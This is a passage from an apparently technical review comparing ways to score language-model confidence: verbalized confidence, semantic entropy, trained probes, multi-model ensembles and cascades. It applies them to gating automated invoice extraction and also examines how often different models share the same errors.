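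| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Measuring agreement among samples worked hardly better than using a good prompt once. Across all four models, semantic entropy averaged 0.76 and the best of the eleven agreement measures reached 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the single distribution prompt. The agreement measures also took about six times as much computation, because each needed five samples as well as the answer being scored, and software then had to compare the samples' meanings. Measures that compared meanings with an entailment model did slightly better than those that compared sentence encodings, which is consistent with the errors that Hoche and colleagues found in encodings.

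Sampling helped much more when each sample included a stated confidence. Averaging over five responses raised the AUROC of all four types of verbalized confidence that Wang and Zhang tried, by 0.05 to 0.09, and cut the ECE of the distribution prompt from 0.14 to 0.09. SteerConf, the method with the highest average AUROC (0.83), also combines agreement with stated confidence. It repeats the question under prompts that encourage more or less caution, then lowers the confidence if the answers or stated confidences change.

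Averaging raised the AUROC of GPT-5-mini, the most accurate of the four models, from 0.82 to 0.85 on two of the three datasets. The overall drop in the table comes entirely from the third, CoQA, where the model made only 28 errors in 500 answers. With so few errors, chance alone can easily move an AUROC by 0.04. Wang and Zhang suggest a different explanation: the model's samples vary more in wording even when they mean the same thing, which would weaken methods that rely on agreement between samples.

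On TruthfulQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.69, while the four types of verbalized confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.80 from a single response. This result is expected in theory for a test built around misconceptions. A method that generates an explanation for every option and then compares them had the highest AUROC, 0.86. It needs a fixed list of options, so the company could use it to sort letters into categories but not to read totals.

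Wang and Zhang also tested a simulated panel, in which five copies of one model play expert roles and five more deliberate over their answers. It averaged 0.79 on the open-ended sets, lower than the distribution prompt when that was averaged over five responses. They suspect that the majority sometimes leads the minority to abandon a correct answer. The copies also share weights, so the panel lacks the independent knowledge that a second model might add.

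The evaluation includes neither token probabilities nor probes, so it doesn't show whether sampling beats scores that need more than text. Wang and Zhang cite broader work, including a 2025 benchmark by Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues that uses the LM-Polygraph software, but note that many surveys discuss methods together even when they require different access to the model. A company that sees only text cannot use a probe, even if it ranks first.

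### A trained probe at strict accuracy targets

Alves and Vermeersch tested the scores that Wang and Zhang left out and measured how many answers a gate could automate using each one. Their small model was Google's gemma-2-2b-it, compressed to four bits per weight. Their probe has 2,305 parameters and reads the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the answer. They fitted it in under two minutes on about 75,000 answers that software had graded.

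They compared the probe with the token log-probability, verbalized confidence and a second call in which the same model judged the answer. They also tested three text-only classifiers, which predict correctness from encodings of the passage, question and answer, and a separate model, Laya, built to output a probability for a yes-or-no question. The table gives results on the 10,705 test questions and on six other question sets not used in training. The text-only classifier shown is a random forest, which had the highest coverage at 95% of the three.

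| Score | AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy | Coverage at 97% accuracy | AUROC, new sets | Coverage at 95%, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 62.1% | 38.2% | 0.82 | 20.7% |
| Text-only classifier | 0.80 | 22.7% | 4.6% | 0.73 | 0.3% |
| Token log-probability | 0.80 | 15.4% | 8.4% | 0.73 | 0.3% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.68 | 0.0% |
| Same model as judge | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.69 | 0.0% |
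| Verbalized confidence | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.60 | 0.0% |

Verbalized confidence allowed no answers to be automated, despite its low ECE of 0.07. The probe's advantage over the other scores grew as the target became stricter. With the probe at the 95% target, 43% of the answers in the review queue were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

The text-only classifier matched the token log-probability's AUROC. It could therefore help a company that receives only the model's text, without probabilities, and has enough labelled answers to train the classifier.

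Automating the 62.1% of answers that the probe's gate releases at the 95% target would save the company nothing, because at the costs used earlier, automating answers that are 95% correct on average costs as much as reviewing them. At the 97% target, each automated answer costs $1.50 instead of $2.50, so the probe would save $382 per 1,000 answers and the token log-probability $84. The answers that the probe's gate releases at 95% but not at 97% are only about 92% correct, so the company should review them.

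Alves and Vermeersch chose these thresholds on the same answers they used to measure coverage, which can make a method look better than it is. To check for this, they set each threshold on nine-tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest. The probe's coverage at the 95% target barely changed, at 61.9%, and it still met every accuracy target. One of the text-only classifiers, with its threshold set for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2% on the remaining answers, so its error rate was nearly double what was intended.

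#### Transfer to new question sets

The six new sets contain 8,724 reading-comprehension questions on material such as biomedical abstracts, film plots and school textbooks. The model answered 65% of them correctly, down from 81% on the original questions. The probe still had the highest AUROC on every set. At a 95% accuracy target, it automated only 20.7% of the new answers, even though Alves and Vermeersch chose the threshold using those same answers. No other method automated more than 0.4%.

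A company would more often keep its old threshold. At the old threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of the probe's automated answers fell from 95% to 88%. Alves and Vermeersch attribute this to harder questions and a shift in the scores, and say that their data do not separate the two. On the original questions, the probe accepted 76.1% of the correct answers and 17.9% of the wrong ones. If it accepted the same shares where only 65% of answers are correct, its automated answers would be roughly 89% accurate. By this rough estimate, the harder questions alone account for nearly all of the fall in accuracy. The shift in scores appears in the share of correct answers that the probe accepted, which fell from 76% to 63%.

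The results behind this average differ widely between sets. At the same threshold, the probe would automate about 82% of the answers on a set of simple factual relations, with 94% of those correct. On textbook questions it would automate about 15%, with 89% correct. On DROP, a set that often requires counting or comparing items in a passage, it would automate about a third, with three quarters correct. If the company used an invoice gate on contracts without first testing it on contracts, the clerks' workload and the error rate could both change sharply.

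#### Limits of the study

All the results come from one small model. A larger model might be better at judging its own answers, so the poor results for verbalized confidence and self-judging may not carry over. A more accurate model would also make fewer errors for the probe to learn from. The training set contained 75,000 checked invoices, and few companies have that many.

Reading-comprehension questions made up 98.5% of the test. The other 164 questions came from TruthfulQA, where the model has to rely on what it has learned. On those, the probe's AUROC was 0.62 and the self-judging score's was 0.66, but the margins of error were too wide to tell which was better. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether a probe can detect misconceptions, the errors a single model is least likely to catch.

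Alves and Vermeersch left out sampling methods because of their cost, so their results don't show whether ten samples would have matched the probe. They work for Egen AI, a consultancy that sells AI services and funded the study. They have not released their code.

### Confident errors and a combined score

Phillips and colleagues compared sampling with a probe that reads the model's activations on the question and predicts whether the answer will be correct. They used general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and two sets of biomedical and medical questions. The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA and the rank correlation between the two methods' scores.

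| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

Semantic entropy performed better on two models, the probe on one, and they tied on Gemma. A company therefore cannot use another model's results to determine which method is better for its own, even when the models are of similar size and the questions are the same.

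For Qwen, semantic entropy was at or near zero on a large share of the questions, and some of those answers were wrong. Semantic entropy cannot detect these unanimous errors, which Phillips and colleagues call "confidently wrong". The probe's risk estimates for answers with zero entropy varied widely and were often higher for the wrong ones.

Ties at zero entropy put a lower limit on the error rate that a gate can reach. Suppose 500 of 1,000 invoices have zero entropy and 40 of those are misread. An entropy threshold releases either all 500 or none, so the strictest gate that automates anything has an error rate of 8%. If a probe can pick out 200 of the 500 with only two errors among them, the gate can automate those 200 at an error rate of 1%.

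Phillips and colleagues combined the two signals with logistic regression:

risk = σ(a + b × entropy score + c × probe's estimated chance of error)

They fitted a, b and c on labelled answers, first with semantic entropy and then with each of two scores that take less compute, the average token log-probability and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy. On average over the four models, adding the correctness probe improved AUROC for all three scores on all three question sets. It also usually improved the trade-off between coverage and errors and brought the actual error rate closer to the target. On biomedical questions, Ministral's entropy scores could not meet strict error targets. With the correctness probe added, they reached lower error rates and stayed closer to those targets.

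The exception was semantic entropy on the medical questions, the hardest of the three sets, where adding the probe did not reliably bring the error rate closer to its target. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong. They also acknowledge that the combined results are slightly too favourable because they fitted the combination on the same answers as the probe. They say the gains require only one pass through the model, which is true for the other two scores, but semantic entropy still requires sampling several answers.

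Because the correlations in the table are modest, some of an ensemble's apparent advantage over semantic entropy alone may come from information that a probe could have extracted from the first model. A fair comparison would set the ensemble against the best combined score that the company can get from one model. If the company has access only to text, that score might come from a method like SteerConf. Wang and Zhang measured an AUROC of 0.89 for SteerConf on TriviaQA questions with the same release of Qwen3-4B. This equals the probe's AUROC, although the two studies differed in their question samples and grading.

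### What distorts the rankings

#### Errors in grading

Every comparison depends on labels of which answers were correct. Wang and Zhang had GPT-5.1 label the open-ended answers by comparing them with reference answers. Even a small rate of grading errors matters when most answers are correct. Suppose a gate automates 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and a judge mislabels 3% of correct and wrong answers alike. The judge marks about 29 correct answers as wrong and misses about one real error, so the measured error rate is 4.9% when the true rate is 2%, and a gate that meets a strict target could appear to fail it.

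The same judge's errors would also lower the measured AUROC. If its mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score, a true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as 0.83 when half the answers are correct, but as 0.72 when 95% are. This could also explain why Wang and Zhang found that most methods had a lower AUROC on CoQA than on the other open-ended sets. They attribute the difference to CoQA's long conversations, but the models were also most accurate on CoQA, at 82% to 96% in most tests, so the judge's errors would have lowered AUROC most there.

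Grading by fixed rules also has problems. Alves and Vermeersch accepted an answer if it contained a reference answer or overlapped with it closely enough. The test questions from SQuAD had an average of 1.7 different reference answers, while the training questions had one each. When they graded the test answers against a single reference, accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. The model's answers were the same, so at least some of the probe's apparent underconfidence came from the difference in grading between training and testing.

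#### Answer length

If a grader wrongly rejects long answers, a useless confidence score can look informative. Suppose a model gives 500 short answers and 500 long ones, and 400 of each are correct, but the grader rejects a fifth of the correct long answers because of the extra words. A score that rates short answers above long ones would then have an AUROC of 0.60, although length has nothing to do with correctness. The same error would inflate the AUROC of the product of token probabilities, which tends to be higher for short answers. Alves and Vermeersch's rules limit how long an answer can be relative to the reference, but their token score is an average over the answer's tokens, which removes most of the direct effect of length.

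Malformed responses, which made small models look better than they were in Tao and colleagues' hesitation ratings, are easier to deal with because a company can detect them with ordinary software. It should remove them before it compares confidence scores.

#### AUROC and ECE without a strict threshold

Neither Tao and colleagues nor Wang and Zhang built their main comparisons around coverage at a strict accuracy target, which can differ widely between methods with the same AUROC. In Alves and Vermeersch's results, their three text-only classifiers and the token log-probability all had an AUROC of 0.80, but their coverage at the 95% target ranged from 9.0% to 22.7%. On the new question sets, Laya had a lower AUROC than the token log-probability (0.68 against 0.73) but automated more of the answers at a 90% target (10.5% against 1.5%).

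ECE can mislead in the opposite direction, because a very accurate model can have a low ECE by being confident about everything. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini answered 95.6% of questions correctly, and its plain verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.01 but an AUROC of 0.68. Averaging over five responses raised the AUROC to 0.73 but worsened the ECE to 0.11. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would have rejected the averaged score, even though it ranked the answers better and recalibration could probably have fixed its scale. Across their 80 models, Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation between ECE and AUROC for the hesitation ratings.

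#### Long-form output

All of these studies tested short answers or multiple-choice questions. Phillips and colleagues say it is unclear whether confident errors, or the benefit of adding a probe, extend to long text. Wang and Zhang describe sampling methods designed for long text but did not test them.

For long text, an evaluator also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. If a reply to a supplier contains ten claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, about 82% of replies are free of errors, by the same calculation used earlier for five invoice fields. The company sends whole replies, so a benchmark that scores separate claims could make its gate look much safer than it is.

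## Experiments that compare one model with several

A company that wants to decide more accurately which answers to automate can pay for a second model or for a larger single model. Researchers first compared these options using image classifiers, which they can train at any size.

### One large network or several small ones

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether an ensemble has any advantage over a single larger network that performs equally well. They trained five copies of each of 13 image classifiers on CIFAR10 or ImageNet, two standard sets of labelled images, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the training images. An ensemble averaged the probabilities from four or five copies. The researchers tested the ensembles on images like those used in training and on shifted images, which came from other sources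 or had artificial blur, fog or similar damage.

Their first test was about disagreement. Let the uncertainty of a prediction be U = 1 − Σp², summed over the classes, which is zero when one class has all the probability. Then

U of the averaged prediction = average U of the members + variance among the members

If two networks are choosing between cat and dog for an image, and one gives cat a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.5, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction gives cat a probability of 0.7 and has an uncertainty of 0.42. The variance between the networks' predictions accounts for the difference of 0.08.

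The variance was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones, and earlier researchers had thought it made ensembles more cautious about unfamiliar images. But when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the variance was almost the same for shifted and familiar images. This does not establish sufficiency as defined earlier, because the comparison did not separate wrong answers from correct ones. At a given level of uncertainty, the variance could still be higher for wrong answers.

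The second test compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on shifted ones. (These scores sum the squared errors over all ten classes, so they are not comparable with the Brier scores above.) For each image, the researchers measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones, about as high as the correlation between two ensembles of matched performance. The ensemble and the wider network therefore helped mostly on the same images.

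In a third test, performance on familiar images predicted performance on shifted images equally well for ensembles and single networks. This also held for ensembles that mixed four network designs of similar accuracy. Abe and colleagues found no reason to prefer an ensemble to a well-chosen single network, apart from practical matters such as cost.

This conclusion is hard to apply to language models. The researchers matched the options on performance but not on cost, and they note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. A company that rents a language model cannot widen it. The members of each ensemble learned from the same images, whereas models from different developers learn from different text. An image classifier gives a probability for every class in one pass, so it doesn't have the copying problem of reasoning models or the problem of one answer having several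 wordings. The researchers also averaged their results over all images rather than measuring them at a strict threshold.

### Calling a second model only when needed

An ensemble can run only some of its members on a given input. With early exit, which Xia and Bouganis applied to ensembles in 2023, it stops after the first member if that member's score is enough to make the decision. An ensemble might then match a larger network while using less computation. Comparing the two at equal performance does not rule this out.

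Calling a second model is useful only if its answer can move an invoice across the threshold of 0.95. Suppose 400 invoices have a score of 0.99, 200 have 0.87 and 400 have 0.575, as in the earlier table. Calling the second model only for the 200 in the middle reduces the total number of calls from 2,000 to 1,200, but may not change any decisions. The second model in the earlier example agreed with 97.9% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. If those rates hold at every score, its agreement raises a score of 0.87 only to 0.92, so the invoice still goes to review. Its disagreement lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.84, which sends the invoice to review instead of automating it. The second model is therefore useful only for the 400 most confident answers, where it would save about $55 before the cost of its calls. Software that stops after one call when the score is 0.99 would miss that saving.

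### Ten samples from one model or two from each of five

Hamidieh and colleagues tested whether other models can help detect such confident errors. On ten tasks, they compared the within-model uncertainty of ten samples from one model with the total uncertainty calculated from two samples from each of five models. Each of the five served in turn as the reference model, and the table gives the averages.

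| Task | Accuracy | AUROC, one model | AUROC, five models | Accuracy at 90% coverage, one model | Accuracy at 90% coverage, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 63% | 0.58 | 0.73 | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 95% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| WMT16 (German to English) | 94% | 0.74 | 0.87 | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| XSum (news summaries) | 23% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 24.4% | 25.6% |
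| NQ-open (real users' questions) | 50% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 53.8% | 53.1% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 58% | 0.77 | 0.82 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| AmbigQA (some ambiguous questions) | 52% | 0.72 | 0.75 | 56.0% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 54.0% | 53.3% |
| QASPER (scientific papers) | 37% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 38.0% | 39.1% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 74% | 0.53 | 0.56 | 74.4% | 74.2% |

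Using five models raised the average AUROC on every task, including by 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on translation. It lowered the AUROC in eight of the 50 combinations of model and task, and five of these involved Llama 3.1. On school mathematics, where Llama was the most accurate of the five models, its AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that disagreement with weaker models may distort the score when the reference model is strong.

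Two of the three largest gains, on CoQA and translation, rest on very few errors. The researchers used 100 prompts per task, and each model made only three to nine errors on each of these two. A language model graded the answers. When people checked 100 answers from two other tasks by hand, they disagreed with its grades on fewer than 6%, but a similar rate of grading mistakes on CoQA could still produce as many false errors as real ones. The gain on HotpotQA has better support because each model made 29 to 42 errors there.

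The better ranking did little for a gate that withholds one answer in ten. At this 90% coverage, accuracy rose on four tasks, stayed level on two and fell on four. At 80% coverage, it rose on eight and fell on two. On CoQA, accuracy at 80% coverage rose from 96.5% to 97.8%, which is about five fewer errors among 400 automated answers. On the eight tasks other than CoQA and translation, it was at most 75%, far below what an invoice gate needs. The study does not report coverage at a strict accuracy target.

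#### Errors that the model repeats

Hamidieh and colleagues also pooled the tasks and found that, among the 5% of answers with the lowest within-model uncertainty, wrong answers had significantly higher cross-model disagreement than correct ones. When they divided the answers into thirds by within-model uncertainty, all five models showed the same pattern in the lowest third, and the difference was smaller in the other two thirds. Xue and colleagues had proposed in 2025 to consult another model only when the first model's uncertainty is intermediate, which would miss the most confident errors.

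This is evidence that the second model adds information that repeated sampling misses. However, the researchers only compared disagreement scores. They did not report how many confident errors a threshold would catch or how many correct answers it would send to review, and a company would need both numbers to work out the saving.

Disagreement between models predicted errors better on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. Across tasks, the AUROC of the cross-model term had a correlation of 0.72 with the overlap between the models' correct answers, and −0.72 with the extra accuracy available from always picking the right model for each question. If the models are accurate on different questions, a correct answer from one is often compared with wrong answers from the others, and the disagreement makes it look unreliable. A group of specialist models may therefore be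 bad at checking answers even if it is good at producing them.

#### Larger models, more samples and stronger baselines

On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.70 for GPT-4o's answers, compared with 0.59 for within-model uncertainty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 0.58 and 0.53, not far above chance (0.5). Both are older commercial models.

Hamidieh and colleagues ran the most direct test of a larger model, using answers to TriviaQA questions from Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. They computed two scores for each model, one from agreement among its own samples and one from comparing its answers with those of four models from other families, each with seven to nine billion parameters. The AUROC of both scores tended to fall as the model being scored grew, but the score that used other models stayed higher, even for a Qwen model with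 32 billion parameters that was much stronger than any of the four. The result counts against relying on one larger model, but it covers one task, and the only single-model score tested was agreement among the model's own samples.

In a further test on TriviaQA, 20 samples from one model gave an average AUROC of 0.77, while one sample from each of five models gave 0.89. The size of this difference is uncertain, because two samples from each of five models averaged 0.87 in this test but 0.82 in the main comparison. Noisy copies of the reference model also helped sometimes, but less than models from other families.

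The researchers did not test the strongest single-model scores available. For answers from Mistral 7B, they tried several scores, including token probabilities, P(True), semantic entropy and combinations of self-consistency with verbalized confidence. The best of these averaged 0.64 over eight tasks, compared with 0.72 for five models. On school mathematics, a method that compares an answer with further samples from the same model reached 0.77, compared with 0.61 for five models. None of the single-model scores came from a trained probe, which allowed far more automation than token probabilities in the study by Alves and Vermeersch.

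### Choosing among several models' answers

Several models can also supply the answer itself. Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, take a majority vote and use token probabilities only when no answer has a clear majority. Every model then scores every candidate answer, and the software picks the one with the highest average:

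score of an answer = average over the models of its log-probability per token

Suppose one model reads a total as 12,500.00 with an average token probability of 0.95, and another reads it as 1,250.00 with 0.80. Software that picks the more confident model's answer would choose 12,500.00. The software could instead have each model score the other's answer too, then average the two models' log-probabilities for each answer. If the first model gives 1,250.00 a probability of 0.90 and the second gives 12,500.00 only 0.30, the averages are −0.16 for 1,250.00 and −0.63 for 12,500.00, so the software picks 1,250.00. Scoring an existing answer takes much less time than generating a new one, but the company needs access to token probabilities from both models.

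Agrawal and colleagues tested three models of seven to eight billion parameters and kept the number of model calls equal across methods. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K with nine calls per question. In the debate, each model answers three times and sees the earlier answers before its second and third attempts.

| Method | Random choice in ties | Scored choice in ties |
|---|---|---|
| best model, nine samples | 82.6% | 82.6% |
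| three models, three samples each | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| three models in a three-round debate | 81% | 84.9% |

Without the debate, asking three models was worse than asking the best one nine times, because the weaker models' answers also counted as votes. The debate did better, but it processes more text for the same number of calls, since the models read each other's answers in later rounds. On ARC, a set of school science questions, one sample from each of three models reached 89.0% with the scored choice, compared with 86.0% for three samples from the best model. On GSM8K, with one sample per model, the reported accuracy of 70% equals the upper bound for any method of choosing. Reaching that bound would require picking a correct answer whenever one was available, so the figure is hard to accept without an explanation.

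These results measure the accuracy of the chosen answer, not how well a gate based on the score would decide which answers to automate. The method skips scoring when there is a majority, because Agrawal and colleagues assume that all the models are very unlikely to give the same wrong answer. A gate built on that assumption would automate every wrong answer that came from a shared misreading.

### A calibrated cascade

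A cascade applies early exit to models of different prices, starting with the cheapest. In *Label with Confidence*, Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024) built one at Amazon to decide whether products belong to a category, such as bicycle parts or bath towels. It starts with a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, then can call a fine-tuned Flan-UL2 and finally Claude Instant. The cascade sorts each model's confidence into bins. For each combination of bins, it uses a rule learned from labelled products to accept an answer, combine the answers so far or call the next model.

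The researchers tested the cascade on about 14,000 products in 12 yes-or-no tasks. They compared it with a vote that always uses all three models and weights each answer by its confidence. The table gives results relative to Llama 2 alone. F1 combines the share of predicted matches that are right with the share of true matches that the system finds.

| Method | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 alone | 1.000 | 1.0 |
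| weighted vote, raw scores | 1.023 | 7.0 |
| weighted vote, calibrated scores | 1.046 | 7.0 |
| cascade, raw scores | 1.016 | 1.9 |
| cascade, calibrated scores | 1.058 | 3.2 |

With 100 labelled products per task, calibration reduced Llama 2's average calibration error from 0.070 to 0.038. Calibration matters more here than for a gate with one model and one threshold, because a weighted vote adds scores from different models and a score of 0.9 has to mean the same thing in each. The cascade also uses one set of bins for all 12 tasks.

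The evidence that the cascade costs less than the vote is more convincing than the evidence that it has a higher F1. Hovsepian and colleagues reported the best of several configurations and tuned the cascade's bins over 400 trials per configuration to maximise average F1 on held-out products. Such repeated tuning can favour the cascade by chance. They also reported no results for Flan-UL2 or Claude Instant alone, so the experiment does not establish that combining models beats using the best one. Because Claude Instant's confidence was not available, they used Llama 2 to score its answers.

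### When sampling costs more than a larger model

A cascade can also sample its cheap model repeatedly before deciding whether to call an expensive one. Let γ be the cost of one answer from the large model, measured in answers from the small one, and e the share of questions that go on to the large model. Sampling k answers to every question and escalating some of them costs k + eγ per question, while always using the large model costs γ. Sampling is therefore cheaper only if

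k + eγ < γ, or γ > k/(1 − e)

In the earlier example of ten samples and 30% escalation, the large model had to cost more than 14.3 times as much as the small one. That minimum falls only to 11.1 times if 10% of questions escalate and rises to 20 times if half do.

Pishehvar and colleagues tested two Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, on 250 GSM8K questions. They estimated from the sizes that the large model used 12 times as much compute per answer. The small model answered 37.2% of the questions correctly and the large one 48.4%. Sending the 56% of questions with the highest semantic entropy to the large model raised accuracy to 52.8%, above either model alone, because the small model was sometimes right where the large one was wrong. However, if one small-model answer counts as one unit of compute, this used 10 + 0.56 × 12, or 16.7 units per question, compared with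 12 for always using the large model.

Using five samples reversed the result. Semantic entropy ranked the small model's errors about as well as with ten samples in the same test (AUROC 0.865 compared with 0.862). Escalating 55% of the questions then cost 11.6 units and gave 52.0% accuracy. That is only nine more correct answers out of 250 than the large model gave, and the researchers tried several escalation rates, so the gain in accuracy may not hold elsewhere.

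The condition is much easier to meet when the alternative is having a clerk review every invoice. At the earlier prices of a cent per reading and $2 per review, ten samples per invoice cost less than full review if the gate sends fewer than 95% of invoices to the clerk, leaving out the cost of errors.

#### Checking for question difficulty

Samples may disagree simply because a question is hard, and a company might be able to detect that difficulty without sampling. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore compared semantic entropy with a measure of difficulty, which on GSM8K was the number of calculation steps in the reference solution. In their main test, semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.649 for the step count. The step count is a demanding baseline because a working system would not have the reference solution.

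On invented arithmetic problems, by contrast, drawing ten samples had no clear advantage over the control. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another, while a score based on the number of digits and operations in the question had 0.839 and 0.830. Ordinary software can read these features from the question. A company can run the same check on its invoices by scoring them on scan quality and format alone. If that works as well as comparing several readings, the company does not need the extra readings.

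Predicting errors is also easier than predicting whether a larger model will fix them. On GSM8K, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.871 for predicting the small model's errors, but 0.734 for predicting which questions the small model got wrong and the large one got right. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, both models were wrong on 72% of the questions in a preliminary check, so escalating those questions could not help, however good the confidence score.

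### Comparisons at equal cost

None of the studies described here compares a trained probe, repeated sampling and several models on the same questions at equal cost. Hamidieh and colleagues did not test a probe. Phillips and colleagues compared a probe with sampling but not with other models. Pishehvar and colleagues report that adding a probe to semantic entropy, then tuning it, raised the AUROC for predicting when escalation would help from 0.733 to 0.895. However, that test had only 26 questions, and the combined score still required repeated sampling.

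Separate results on TriviaQA suggest that the missing comparison between a probe and an ensemble matters. The probe of Phillips and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.89 on four small models, and the five-model score in the main comparison by Hamidieh and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.90. The studies used different models and graded answers differently, so these figures do not show which method is better. But a probe, which needs only one answer, might provide much of the benefit of four extra models.

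The results also depend on what the researchers hold equal. Hamidieh and colleagues matched the number of samples, but on a single graphics processor the five models took 392 seconds and the one model took 244, mostly because the software had to load each model in turn. If compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, ten samples from models with eight billion parameters take about as much compute as two from a model with 40 billion. None of these studies compares those two options, which would be the closest equivalent for language models of the comparison by Abe and colleagues.

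Using several models sometimes takes less compute than sampling one model repeatedly. By the same estimate, two samples from a 32-billion-parameter model and two from each of four eight-billion-parameter models take about 40% of the compute of ten samples from the large model. If Hamidieh and colleagues kept to ten samples in their test of the larger Qwen model, adding the smaller models improved its score and reduced the compute needed to calculate it.

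Training the probe also requires labelled answers, and Alves and Vermeersch used about 75,000. A company can calculate cross-model disagreement without any labels. It still needs some to set the threshold, but it could start with far fewer.

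## How often different models make the same mistake

A second model cannot catch an error that it also makes, such as reading 1.250 as 1.25. Most measurements of how often models share errors come from multiple-choice tests, because many models have answered the same questions and software can grade their answers.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models chooses the same wrong option on questions that both get wrong. This excludes correct answers, on which accurate models agree anyway. The data come from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, provided answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The one run by Stanford's HELM project provided answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options.

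When two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on HELM. If models picked wrong options at random, the rates would be 13% and 33%. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of HELM pairs were above the random rate.

When two models both missed a question in the Hugging Face data, they were 7.6 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer if they had the same base architecture and 6.6 points more likely if they came from the same developer. On HELM, a shared developer raised this likelihood by only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average were 13.6 points more likely to give the same wrong answer. Company names are also an unreliable guide to which models share errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same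 wrong answer to 99.9% of the HELM questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

A gate depends on a slightly different number, the share of the first model's errors that the second repeats. Kim and colleagues also report how often pairs agree overall and how often they agree when at least one is wrong. Together, these figures give a rough estimate of that share for two equally accurate HELM models from different developers.

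| Accuracy of each model | Same wrong option when both err | First model's errors that the second repeats | Answers on which they agree | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (average) | 60% | 34% | 69% | 86% |
| 85% (one standard deviation higher) | 74% | 45% | 86% | 92% |

Voting between two equally accurate models doesn't improve accuracy, because picking at random when they differ leaves it at 71% or 85%, depending on the pair. Reviewing the answers on which they differ removes about two-thirds of the average model's errors. For the more accurate pair it removes only 55%, so reviewing disagreements catches a smaller share of errors as models improve.

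### How the answer format changes the rate

Multiple-choice questions make shared errors more likely because they offer few ways to be wrong. If two models choose independently and wᵢ is the share of wrong answers that go to wrong option i, the chance that their wrong answers match is

Σ wᵢ²

If two models are both wrong and choose independently among equally tempting wrong options, the chance that they choose the same one is 1/3 with three wrong options and 1/9 with nine. On a yes-or-no question the chance is 1, because there is only one wrong answer. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 of them, so disagreement between the models could not have flagged those errors.

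Wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If one of three attracts 80% of the wrong answers and the others 10% each, two models that both answer wrongly will choose the same option 66% of the time, even if their choices are otherwise independent. A tempting option could therefore explain much of the 60% rate on HELM. A preference for certain answer letters can also produce shared errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found such a preference across 24 models by rotating the options, though the effect depended largely on one very small model.

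Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for the fact that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and, for each pair, estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the errors of the other 36 models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the highest possible agreement, pairs typically scored between about 0.09 and 0.17, so tempting answers explain only part of the overlap. The correction helps in choosing between partner models, but a gate will automate a shared error whatever its cause.

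An invoice total can be wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two random misreadings will seldom match. Two models that use the same wrong rule to decide whether a full stop marks decimals or thousands will still match every time. The rates above therefore probably overstate how often models make the same random error in extracted data, but they are little help in estimating how often models share a misconception.

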